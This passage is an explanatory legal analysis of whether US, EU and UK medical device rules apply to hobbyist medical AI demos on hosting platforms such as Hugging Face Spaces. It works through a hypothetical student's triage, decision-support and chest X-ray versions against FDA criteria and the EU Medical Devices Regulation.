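# Do medical device rules reach hobbyist AI demos on public hosting platforms?

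## Hosted medical AI demos and the basic terms of device law

Medical device law governs products for diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. It developed around physical goods, such as syringes and pacemakers, and the companies that make them. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, it also covers software, including AI programs. A company that sells hospitals software for finding tumours on scans knows this and employs people to handle compliance.

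A good deal of medical AI now reaches the public informally. Students, doctors and amateur programmers write small programs that read scans, suggest treatments or perform triage (sorting patients by how urgently they need care). They post these as hosted demos, which are AI programs that anyone can run in a browser on a public site. The site is a hosting platform, a service that stores and runs programs other people upload. One of the best known is run by the company Hugging Face, which calls its demo pages Spaces. Many of the people who post there are hobbyist makers, who build and post demos without a business behind them. Their medical demos usually carry a line saying the program is not for clinical use.

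### From model to public web page

Hobbyist makers rarely train an AI model from scratch. Some start from an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, run and alter. Google's MedGemma family is an obvious choice for medicine. Google describes it as its most capable set of open models for understanding medical text and images, and the smaller versions have about 4 billion parameters, few enough to run on a single graphics chip. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) announced a successor on 3 December 2026 for building clinical tools that run on servers or offline devices. Other makers rent a model that stays on the computers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the demo sends each visitor's question there along with a paid access key.

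Next the maker writes instructions, often a page or less of plain English, which the program sends to the model before the visitor's message. For a triage demo, they might tell the model to ask about age and how long the symptoms have lasted, and to send anyone with crushing chest pain to an emergency department. This step is easy to overlook because it involves no programming, but it matters legally, since a general-purpose model has no particular medical purpose until someone gives it one.

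The maker then builds a web page for the model, a procedure Hugging Face teaches beginners with a program that recognises hot dogs. The maker opens a repository (a folder that keeps a history of every change) and adds two files, one that lists the software the program needs and one that calls the model and draws the page with Gradio, a free toolkit for building such pages. The platform installs the listed software and starts the program. The steps are the same for a model that classifies chest X-rays. Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* explains that the maker also picks a name, a visibility setting and, optionally, a licence, and that the platform rebuilds and restarts the demo after every change to the files. The public version can therefore change several times in an afternoon. No step requires a clinician, a test on patients or a statement of what the program is for.

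Hugging Face's *More ways to create Spaces* describes an even shorter route, a button on most model pages that turns the model directly into a demo. AI coding tools have also reduced the work needed for more ambitious projects. *The demo works. That's the easy part* (2026), from the clinicians' newsletter Loading Dose AI, describes a cardiologist who used such a tool to build a working patient app in a week, then wrote a journal article about what the demo had left out.

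Hosting a demo on Hugging Face used to be free and is still cheap. In July 2026 a nonprofit that teaches programming to teenagers complained, in a forum thread headed *Gradio SDK now marked as “Paid” when creating a new Space*, that new free accounts could no longer choose Gradio. A free account can still host two demos on shared graphics chips if it has a verified email address and more than 30 days of history, according to Hugging Face's *Spaces ZeroGPU*. Makers who want more can subscribe, which Hugging Face's *Subscribe to Pro* priced at $9 a month. Visitors can use the demos for free, with two minutes of chip time a day without an account and five with a free one, which is probably enough to ask a small model a few questions.

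### Agentic demos and copies

An agentic demo takes several steps before it recommends something, such as asking questions, searching and calling tools, whereas a plain chatbot simply answers the visitor's message. The program sends the model that message and a list of available tools, for instance a search over medical guidelines or a risk score calculator. The model returns either a question for the visitor or a request to run a tool. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, repeating this until the model produces a recommendation. A visitor who reports a three-day headache may see two questions and an answer, but not the half a dozen searches the program ran.

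Makers can also fix the order of the steps in advance, which no longer takes much programming. *Wire It, Run It, Deploy It* (Sharma and Abid, 2026) presents a Gradio feature that lets people connect steps on a drag-and-drop canvas and deploy the result to Spaces with one command. The UK government background paper *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025) uses "agentic AI" a little more narrowly, for AI that coordinates several specialist AI systems on a complex task.

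A visitor can copy a public Hugging Face demo in a few clicks by choosing "Duplicate this Space" from its menu. The copy goes to the visitor's own account, private at first, where they can rename, edit and publish it. As with a new demo, they need a paid plan or one of the free slots. The copy includes the code and any instructions and disclaimer written into it, but the new owner can delete the disclaimer. Access keys are not copied, so a copy that uses a rented model will not work until the new owner supplies a key, while one that runs an open-weight model needs no such key. Makers who do not want their demos copied can pay for a "protected" setting that hides the code but keeps the running program public. Who is responsible for an altered copy is a separate and difficult question.

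### What the three legal systems share

American, European and British device law differ in ways that matter to hobbyists, but they share a vocabulary. Much of it comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators. Its members include the US and the UK (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025, *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*), as well as the EU. The forum cannot make law, but its definitions are a useful record of what regulators agree on.

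The definitions agree that a product's intended purpose determines whether it is a medical device. Under IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2013), a medical device is any article, including software, that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, including the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, treatment or alleviation of disease. The EU's list of purposes, quoted in Pharma Deutschland's *Medical Device*, adds prediction and prognosis. Software can meet the definition without being part of a machine, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and regardless of the type of technology. Software that is itself a medical device is called medical device software. A product is not a medical device just because it can be used medically, so a kitchen thermometer sold for cooking does not qualify even though it can take a child's temperature.

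American lawyers call this purpose the intended use, and European and British lawyers call it the intended purpose. Both terms refer to what the maker intends the product to be used for. IMDRF defines this as the manufacturer's "objective intent", as shown by the specifications, instructions and information that the manufacturer provides. Marketing material can count too. Because the intent is "objective", regulators look at what the maker wrote and published rather than what the maker privately had in mind. Companies set out their purpose in a formal statement. The British guidance *Crafting an intended purpose* requires this statement to cover what the product does, whom it benefits, who should use it and where. The longer list in IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) includes the disease or condition, contraindications,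 and how the software's inputs and outputs fit into the course of care.

Hobbyists seldom write anything of the kind, so a regulator would have to infer the purpose from the demo's title, its description, the sample questions on the page and, where the code is public, the instructions to the model. A "research only" line is one more piece of evidence. Perhaps the most important difference among the three systems could be how much weight they give that line against the rest.

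Device law puts the main duties on the manufacturer, which IMDRF defines as any natural or legal person who is responsible for designing or making a device and intends to offer it to users "under his name". A student can meet this definition as easily as a corporation, and it does not require payment or profit. It does require an intention to make the device available. *Build Your Own Healthcare AI Assistant with MedGemma, Ollama, and Open WebUI* (Mahabaleshwara, 2026) shows readers how to run a medical chatbot entirely on their own computer. A reader who follows the tutorial and keeps the result private has not made it available to anyone, but a reader who posts the same program on a public site has.

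In the EU and the UK, most duties begin when a product is placed on the market, meaning it is made available in a territory for the first time. This concept fits goods that change hands better than a web page that people visit. EU law also uses the concept of "putting into service", which is when a final user first gets a device that is ready for its intended purpose. Another EU condition is that the supply, paid or free, must take place in a business-related context, which EU law calls a commercial activity.

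Where the duties apply, they are heavy for one person. British manufacturers must run a system for monitoring how a device performs after release, write a plan for that monitoring, and report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator. *Information on how AI is used in Health* lists these among the requirements that the MHRA introduced or reinforced for Great Britain in June 2025. A student would probably struggle to keep meeting them after a course ends.

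Riskier devices face stricter checks before release. In Great Britain, the manufacturer of a low-risk device declares that it meets the requirements. For medium- and high-risk devices, an independent organisation called an Approved Body examines evidence including the clinical data, risk management and instructions for use, and the manufacturer registers the device with the MHRA before placing it on the market. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules, which have a similar split between self-declaration and outside assessment. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does most of the reviewing itself. Each system has its own risk classes, but IMDRF identifies features that tend to matter in all of them, including the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role of the output in care. It also lists the capacity for varying degrees of autonomy as a source of risk specific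 to software, and an agentic demo has more autonomy than a lookup table.

There are few precedents for generative AI programs such as chatbots, the kind that hobbyists now build most easily. In 2026, a government spokesperson told the trade news site MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which used generative AI.

### A student's triage agent, in three versions

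Suppose a student builds a triage agent on an open-weight model and posts it on a hosting platform with the label "research only, not medical advice". The student has no company and takes no money for the agent. The agent exists in three versions.

| Version | Who uses it | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Members of the public | Their own symptoms, in a conversation | What to do: stay at home, see a doctor this week, go to an emergency department |
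| B | Clinicians | A description of a patient | Possible diagnoses, with links to sources |
| C | Anyone with an image file | A chest X-ray | Likely findings, such as pneumonia |

Versions A and B could share a model and nearly all their code, but that similarity matters little in device law. IMDRF treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their intended contexts of use differ, and the instructions that turn A into B change both the user and the task.

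Version A gives answers directly to people, with nobody to check them. The potential audience is large. In a survey cited by the UK background paper, just under one person in ten named AI chatbots as the source they most often use for health and care purposes. With Version B, a trained reader reviews the output before it affects the patient. Version B is an example of clinical decision support, software that gives recommendations on a patient's care, and US law excludes some software of that type from the definition of a device. It links to sources so that a clinician can check the suggestions instead of taking them on trust.

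Version C is the closest to commercial tools. According to MedTech Dive, two companies are developing generative AI that interprets chest X-rays and drafts reports, and the FDA has given both tools its "breakthrough" designation. Those companies expect to go through review. The student's program does a similar job with a one-line disclaimer, and the student hasn't specified whether the X-rays should come from radiologists testing the software or from patients uploading their own.

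### Device, responsible person, action

Whether device rules "reach" the student's demo involves three questions: whether the program is a device, whether the law holds anyone responsible for it, and whether any authority acts. The answers can differ. Version A might meet the EU's definition of a device, yet nobody would have a manufacturer's duties if a student's free upload is not a commercial activity. Version C might be a device with an identifiable manufacturer and still stay online for years because no regulator has noticed it. Regulators also sometimes announce that they will not enforce a rule that still applies, which lawyers call enforcement discretion. The maker is then still in breach of the rule but unlikely to hear from the regulator.

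If the student's model is MedGemma, Google's terms of use apply as well as the law. According to The Decoder's *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis*, the terms require anyone using the model for direct diagnosis or treatment of patients to get approval from the relevant device authority, and developers must pass the restrictions on to third parties. A student who ignores those terms has broken an agreement with Google, but whether the student has also broken device law depends on the statutes.

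## United States law: the device definition and intended use

The FDA regulates medical devices under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In practice, section 201(h) of the Act sets two conditions for a device. The product must be an instrument, apparatus, machine, implant or "other similar or related article", or a part or accessory of one. Its makers must also intend it to diagnose a disease or other condition, to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A product that works mainly by chemical action in the body is a drug instead. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act excluded certain kinds of software from the definition, and section 520(o) lists them.

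A medical demo is therefore a device if it meets two conditions, which people often treat as one. Its maker must have intended a medical use, and the demo must not fit an exclusion. The exclusions apply to each function separately, so one demo can contain both device and non-device functions.

### How FDA works out what a maker intends

Under the federal regulation 21 CFR 801.4 (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*), intended use depends on the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. The international definition also uses an objective test. The responsible people's statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it can all show their intent. "Labelling" in the Act includes written material that accompanies a product, so the responsible person for a hosted demo is normally whoever wrote the page.

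FDA last revised the regulation in 2021 and explained its reading in the Federal Register (2021), the government's official journal. It said that courts look to any relevant source for evidence of intended use, in reply to a commenter who had argued that only promotional claims should count. Its examples from past cases included suggestive product names, hidden web page keywords (meta-tags), shipping orders, private correspondence and statements in training sessions. In one import case, FDA relied partly on edits that had removed references to the amount of a psychoactive ingredient from the importer's website and blog.

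Most of this evidence has a counterpart in a hosted demo, including the search tags and any forum post in which the maker announced it. If a student rewrites the description after a complaint, the earlier wording stays in the repository's history, which anyone can read if the code is public. The instructions to the model are probably evidence of design. FDA's example is a stent that its maker has sized for a use other than the stated one, and a prompt that tells a model when to send people to an emergency department looks like the software equivalent.

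Courts don't have to accept a seller's claim that a product is for research only. In *United States v. Dessart* (2016), the defendant ran a website that sold steroids, human growth hormone and the active ingredients of drugs such as Viagra, and described them as "for research only". The judge told the jurors to consider what a reasonable person would conclude from all the relevant information, and that they were not bound by a seller's own statements if other evidence conflicted. The jury convicted on every count. In a 1992 case about surgeons' gloves, which are devices, the manufacturer argued that it did not intend the gloves for medical procedures. The court disagreed, partly because the only customer bought them solely for medical use.

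These cases differ from a student's demo because the defendants sold physical goods, mostly drugs, and used disclaimers as cover, while a student's disclaimer may be sincere. But the cases do show that courts weigh a disclaimer against everything else on the page. "Research only" is a believable description of version C (the chest X-ray reader) if it offers a fixed set of public sample images and a table of error rates. If it has an upload button under the heading "Check your X-ray", the disclaimer probably won't help much.

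Under 801.4, a maker's knowledge that people use a product for an unlabelled purpose can be evidence of intent. The regulation has one protection: FDA won't infer that a firm intends an unapproved new use solely because it knows health care providers use its product that way. But this covers only devices that FDA has already authorised or has exempted from premarket notification, and a hobbyist's demo is normally neither. If someone posts a general text summariser and then reads in the comments that visitors are using it to interpret their blood tests, those comments are potential evidence of intent, though a court would probably want more.

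Courts have not completely settled whether intent can rest on anything other than claims. In a 2000 case about tobacco, four dissenting Supreme Court justices accepted FDA's broad view, and the majority declined to decide. FDA says most lower courts agree with it, although it said so while arguing its own case. The dispute rarely matters for hobbyists, because a demo title such as "AI Symptom Triage" is itself a claim.

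### The four criteria for clinical decision support

The exclusion most relevant to hosted demos is section 520(o)(1)(E), which removes some clinical decision support software from the device definition. To qualify, the software must meet all four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading. FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. It binds neither FDA nor the public.

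Under Criterion 1, the software must not be intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiogram (ECG) machine. FDA interprets this broadly. A picture taken for a non-medical purpose becomes a medical image once software analyses it for a medical one, which would include a holiday photo that shows a mole. Software that diagnoses bronchitis from a recorded cough also fails the criterion, because FDA treats the sound as a signal. A stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, but a single blood glucose result from a laboratory is not.

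Under criterion 2, the software must display, analyse or print medical information. This can be patient information, such as symptoms, test results or a discharge summary, or general material, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines. FDA expects the general material to be independently verified and to omit nothing important.

Criterion 3 requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional, which FDA defines as someone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body to provide care. The software may offer options, even ranked ones, but FDA says it must not give a specific diagnostic or treatment directive or be intended to replace the professional's judgement.

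Criterion 4 requires that the maker intend the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. FDA recommends that makers name the intended user and patient population, explain in plain language how the algorithm works and what data it is based on, describe the validation results, and flag missing or unexpected inputs. FDA does not consider software for urgent decisions to meet this criterion, because a clinician would have little time to review the basis for a recommendation. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to trust automated suggestions too much, which gets worse under time pressure.

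The main change in January 2026 concerned software that gives a single output instead of a list of options, which the 2022 guidance treated as a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out that this wording is gone, although FDA still maintains that a "specific" output or directive fails criterion 3. The agency now says it will exercise enforcement discretion when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other requirements. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* notes that such software technically remains a regulated product.

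The guidance pairs its examples of acceptable single answers with near neighbours that remain devices:

| FDA does not intend to enforce | FDA still intends to enforce |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |
| Drafts a report with a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |

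These examples all assume that a professional will review the output. An article in the National Law Review notes that FDA no longer lists time-critical decisions as a reason for software to fail criterion 3. Software that supports such decisions still fails criterion 4, so the change makes little difference for emergency uses.

Critics of FDA's reading, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, complained that the 2022 guidance imposed conditions that were arguably not in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA defended its position when it denied a formal petition in January 2025, then withdrew part of that position a year later. A hobbyist could use this criticism, because the four statutory criteria don't mention single answers and, since the Supreme Court's *Loper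 Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. But the criticism applies only to conditions that FDA added. The words "health care professional" and "medical image" are in the statute itself, and they decide versions A and C.

The Secretary of Health and Human Services can still bring a software function that meets all four criteria back under device law if it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must first give notice and allow public comment.

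### The student's three versions

| Criterion | A: symptoms from the public | B: case descriptions from clinicians | C: chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Meets | Meets, if it accepts only text | Fails |
| 2. Medical information | Probably meets | Depends on the sources | Fails, in FDA's reading |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Fails | Probably meets | Fails if it names a diagnosis |
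| 4. Professional can check the basis | Fails | Depends on the documentation | Unlikely |

Version A, the triage chatbot, does not meet the criteria because its users are members of the public. FDA states that software making recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Linking to sources or adding a warning does not change who the user is. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department is urgent, so the chatbot would have a problem under criterion 4 even if its users were nurses.

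FDA may nevertheless have decided to leave some programs like this alone. The guidance refers readers to older policies that still apply, including *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications*, last revised in 2022. That policy lists software for which FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion. One entry is software that asks about symptoms in a questionnaire and recommends a type of health care facility. Another, which is close to version A, is software that uses a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to consult a provider.

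It is unclear whether a generative chatbot qualifies. FDA seems to have written the entries for software with fixed questions and answers, which someone could check in full before release. A language model generates its replies during the conversation, so a visitor who reports a headache might get advice to stop taking a blood pressure drug. That is treatment advice, which the entries don't cover. Version A is therefore almost certainly a device in US law, but a student who limits it to choosing between home, a doctor and an emergency department has a reasonable argument that FDA has promised not to act.

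Version B, which gives clinicians a list of possible diagnoses with links, has the best chance of falling outside the device definition. The links help with criterion 4, though probably less than the student would hope. One of FDA's examples of a device is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its makers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and stated its purpose, its users and a summary of its performance. But it fails criterion 4 because clinicians cannot see which inputs it considers, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables drove a particular recommendation. Another example, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies, fails because it neither provides the full study reports nor identifies the studies that best match the patient.

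A student who writes a page of instructions for an open-weight model will find it hard to do better than those two products. The student largely doesn't know what data the model was trained on, and a link the model attaches to a diagnosis may not be the reason it chose that diagnosis. A more promising design would retrieve passages from a named guideline, show them beside the patient's details and state what information is missing. The items on FDA's list are recommendations, and makers can use other approaches as long as a professional can really review the basis for the software's output.

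Version B still has two practical problems. First, anyone can open a public page, even one that says it is for clinicians. The criteria depend on the intended user, and the guidance does not require a login, but a student who advertises the demo on a patient forum creates evidence that it is intended for patients. Second, model output varies. The same instructions may produce five possible diagnoses for one case and a single confident one for the next, so researchers have begun to test models against the criteria.

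Version C fails criterion 1 because it analyses an X-ray. Giving a ranked list of possibilities doesn't change this, since FDA's examples of devices include software that produces such a list from an image. Replacing the image with the radiologist's written report would remove this problem, but it would also defeat the purpose of the demo. The student's better argument is that version C has no medical purpose because it exists to test a model, and that argument depends on what the page looks like.

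### General wellness products and general chatbots

Section 520(o) also excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A demo that suggests bedtime routines would qualify. FDA also has a broader policy for low-risk "general wellness" products, including hardware. It revised that policy in January 2026, on the same day as the decision support guidance.

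The revision mostly concerns wearables. FDA will not focus its oversight on products that measure physiological parameters such as blood glucose, blood pressure and oxygen saturation if they meet certain criteria, according to an article in the National Law Review. The law firm Hooper Lundy says makers must intend these products only for wellness-related use. Six months earlier FDA had sent the wearables company WHOOP a warning letter about a blood pressure feature. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* finds that the boundaries are clearer but that questions remain about how much validation is enough.

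None of this helps the student much. All three versions deal directly with illness, and calling version A a "wellness companion" would not change what it does when someone reports chest pain. The policy could help a hobbyist who builds a chatbot about exercise or sleep, though that may change if the chatbot answers visitors' questions about a disease.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT often answer medical questions, but FDA has not clearly explained in public when such a product becomes a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA's August 2026 discussion paper acknowledges that health care already uses generative AI tools for many purposes, "some or all of which" may be outside the focus of the agency's device oversight. The discussion paper does not specify which purposes. On a strict reading of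 801.4, the makers of general chatbots know that people use them for health advice, and that knowledge can be evidence of intended use. FDA does not appear to have pursued this theory, which is a poor fit for a product with so many uses. The student has a weaker case for falling outside the device rules than the company whose model the demo runs on, because the student gave a general tool a medical purpose.

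### Arguments that a free demo is outside the law

Hobbyist makers have several arguments that do not depend on the four criteria. The best is that they are not selling anything. Several FDA duties apply only to devices in "commercial distribution", which eCFR's *Definitions* describes as distribution of a device "held or offered for sale". A free demo with no paid version doesn't clearly fit that description. The same regulation defines an establishment, which must register with FDA, as "a place of business", and a student's bedroom probably isn't one.

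The duties that depend on this are important ones:

- registering with FDA as a device establishment
- listing the device with FDA
- submitting a premarket notification, also called a 510(k), in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

Another provision, 21 CFR 807.65(f), exempts people from registration if they make devices solely for research, teaching or analysis and do not put them into commercial distribution. This easily covers a class project that stays in the class, but a public triage page is harder to describe as "solely" for research or teaching once strangers use it for their own symptoms.

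A hobbyist with no duty to register may still be exposed to enforcement if the demo is dangerous. The Act's main prohibition, in section 301, covers introducing an adulterated or misbranded device into interstate commerce, and it does not mention a sale. A device can be misbranded because its labelling is false or misleading, or adulterated because it is in the highest risk class and lacks FDA approval. New types of device are in that class by default until FDA moves them to a lower one. The Act also presumes the connection with interstate commerce in enforcement cases. Courts have sometimes read "held for sale" broadly as well. In the *Diapulse* case (1975), a federal appeals court applied it to machines that doctors used to treat patients. Those doctors were running businesses, though, and applying the phrase to a student who earns nothing would go much further.

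A maker's argument that a hosted demo is a service and not an "article" looks weak, even though the student ships nothing and visitors receive only text on a screen. Congress would have had no reason to exclude particular "software functions" from the device definition in 2016 if the definition did not already cover software, and the exclusions do not depend on where the software runs. The international definition that regulators share also covers software in the cloud. The argument may have a little more force against the words "introduction into interstate commerce", which fit shipped goods better than web pages, but relying on it would be risky.

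The free speech argument has some legal basis, because American courts treat computer code as a form of expression. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted this but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the government could regulate what the code did. By that logic, a student who publishes source code and a paper about it has a stronger free speech claim than one who runs the program for patients.

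A related objection is that FDA uses people's words against them when it infers intent from what they say. In its Federal Register preamble, FDA answers that the regulation describes evidence and does not itself restrict speech. Courts have repeatedly accepted that the government may use speech to prove intent, and the preamble cites an 1888 Supreme Court decision about a manufacturer of an oily substance that was legal unless its maker intended it as food. This answer is incomplete for a chatbot, because a stent does something physical whatever its maker says about it, while version A produces only words. Requiring FDA review of those words in advance looks more like a restriction on speech than requiring tests of a stent does. No court seems to have decided this question for medical chatbots. FDA probably still has the stronger position where a program takes in an individual's symptoms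 and tells that person what to do, which is closer to practising medicine than to publishing a textbook.

Under 21 CFR 807.65(c), manufacturers of general-purpose articles, such as chemical reagents or laboratory equipment, do not have to register if trained people generally know the articles' uses and the manufacturer neither labels nor promotes them for medical uses. A general language model is a reasonable modern analogue. The exemption also removes the premarket notification duty, which applies only to people who must register. It doesn't cover the student, because all three versions have a medical label.

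Under a long-standing FDA compliance policy, a firm can advertise or display a device while its 510(k) clearance is pending, but cannot take orders for it. The policy was written for trade show displays by firms that have already applied for clearance. A public demo goes well beyond display because visitors use it on themselves.

A maker doing actual research can use the investigational device rules in 21 CFR part 812. Even for studies without significant risk, these rules generally require approval from an ethics board, informed consent from participants and a label that identifies the device as investigational. They also forbid promoting the device as safe or effective for its purpose. The phrase "For research use only" has a formal meaning in US device law, but it applies to laboratory test products, so adding it to a chatbot does not give a hobbyist the legal status that goes with it.

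### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

FDA published its discussion paper on 18 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The paper defines generative AI as models that emulate their input data to generate synthetic content such as text and images, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Versions A and B fit this definition. Version C fits if the student uses a model that writes a report, but probably doesn't if the student uses an older kind of classifier that returns a percentage for pneumonia.

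FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not change the law. On its web page for the paper, FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. FDA also states that the paper does not address whether the agency already has the legal authority for the approaches discussed. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks most of the paper's ideas about development and premarket review fit existing processes, while its ideas about monitoring products after release may need new powers. Covington raises a more basic gap for hobbyists, that the paper does not help in deciding whether a program is a device at all.

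The paper does offer a way to think about risk, using two axes. The first is what the software does, and Lenz lists its four levels as non-directive, action-directing, action-taking with a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. The second is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary, places a risk score for a future heart problem at the low end of the first axis and an instruction to seek emergency care further up. Version A gives that instruction. It also ranks high on the second axis, since a wrong "stay at home" can be fatal.

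FDA recognises that the levels may blend. A conversation can start with general information and become more directive with each turn, which is a problem for a maker who has labelled a chatbot "educational". The agency is also considering whether tools for patients carry more risk than tools for professionals, because patients are less able to judge an answer. It also notes the risk that triage tools could send too many people to hospital or too few.

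A disclaimer doesn't move a program down the scale. The discussion paper acknowledges that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an action-directing output less directive, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) agrees. This point concerns risk, not whether a program is a device, but it fits with how FDA treats disclaimers as evidence of intent.

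FDA discusses agentic systems separately. It notes that some may not be subject to device regulation and proposes no special framework for the rest. But it asks whether they need extra evaluation or oversight because they act in several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer opportunities for a person to intervene. The number of steps does not determine a system's level on the first axis. An agentic demo that runs six searches and then recommends a doctor's visit is action-directing. If it booked the appointment itself, it would be action-taking, and without supervision it would be at the top of the scale.

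For devices in general, the paper suggests an evaluation modelled on how clinicians are trained and licensed. Makers would run standard tests of the software's knowledge and safety behaviour, then confirm the results in clinical settings, for example by "shadow deployment", where the software runs alongside real care without affecting it. FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that FDA has made similar suggestions before and been reluctant to follow them. This trade would suit a company better than a student, because nobody will be monitoring the student's demo next year.

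The paper's most practical idea for small makers is a "Foundation Model Device Master File", in which developers of foundation models, the large general models that other people build products on, could voluntarily give FDA confidential information about a model. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file when applying for authorisation, so a small maker would not have to describe a model whose inner workings it has never seen. The file would not amount to approval of the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the device maker would still have to show that the finished product is safe and effective. FDA also asks how device makers should detect changes that a developer makes to a model after release. A hobbyist who rents a model from a large company may not find out about those changes.

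FDA received more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory affairs staff, describes as offering competing views. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, health care providers and device companies among the commenters. The Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers and AI developers, supports the two axes in principle but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. It asks FDA to settle whether a function is a device before assessing its risk, and not to presume that software is riskier just because patients use it. It argues that a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is very different from one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. That distinction is fair, and version A falls on the riskier side of it.

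FDA does not appear to have taken a further formal step by early December 2026. Covington warns that guidance could take months or years. It compares the paper with FDA's earlier work on AI devices, which began with a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021 and produced its main guidance documents years later. During that period FDA made policy partly through decisions on individual products. MedTech Dive reports that companies that expect to be regulated want more clarity now, and a lawyer who advises the industry told the site that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig." The first decisions on generative AI will depend on companies applying for authorisation, which hobbyists rarely do.

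## European Union law: intended purpose and commercial activity

The main EU statute on medical devices mostly applies to products that someone supplies in the course of a commercial activity, a limit set out in the definitions at its start. A hobbyist who argues "I'm not selling anything" can point to those definitions, whereas the same argument in the United States relies on scattered phrases such as "commercial distribution" and "held for sale". A student who posts a free triage agent may well have made a medical device under EU law and still owe none of a manufacturer's duties.

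The relevant statute is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Devices Regulation or MDR, which applies directly in every EU member state. Lawmakers have amended it several times, and the EU's legal database dates the current consolidated text to 19 July 2026. This section uses the 2017 definitions, so anyone relying on an exact phrase should check it against the consolidated text.

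### The definitions

The MDR's definition of a medical device is close to the international one and depends on whether the manufacturer intends the product for one of a list of medical purposes. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) add that software qualifies when the manufacturer "specifically" intends such a purpose. General-purpose software does not qualify, even when used in a hospital, and neither does software for lifestyle and well-being.

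The intended purpose is the use that follows from "the data supplied by the manufacturer" on the label, in the instructions for use, in promotional material or statements, and in the clinical evaluation (the manufacturer's review of clinical evidence). This definition is narrower than the American test because it doesn't mention the product's design, its distribution or the maker's knowledge of how people use it. Visitors' comments about a medical use, which FDA could treat as evidence of intent, don't clearly count under the EU definition.

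The student's instructions to the model are a harder case. If the code is private, visitors don't see them, so the student has arguably not "supplied" them to anyone. In a public repository, anyone can read them, and they are probably the student's frankest statement of purpose.

A disclaimer carries more formal weight under EU law than in the United States because it is one of the manufacturer's statements to users about the product. The Johner Institute, a consultancy that advises device makers, recommends that open-source developers state explicitly that their software is not a medical device and is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. But the page title and the sample questions are also the manufacturer's statements. If the student puts "research only" above the prompt "What are your symptoms?", the two statements conflict, and an authority would probably give more weight to the prompt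 because it tells visitors what to do.

A manufacturer is again whoever makes a device, or has one made, and markets it under their own name or trademark, so a student can be one. Making a device available on the market means supplying it, paid or free, for distribution, consumption or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The commercial activity condition matters most to hobbyists. It also applies to placing on the market, which is the first such supply. Guidance from June 2025 on app platforms, discussed in Osborne Clarke's *EU confirms app stores and developers are subject to medical device laws* (2025), treats an upload as the moment of placing on the market.

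### Two rulings on medical purpose

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the final authority on EU law, has decided two cases that are relevant to demos. Both concerned the directive that preceded the MDR, whose definition of a device was similar.

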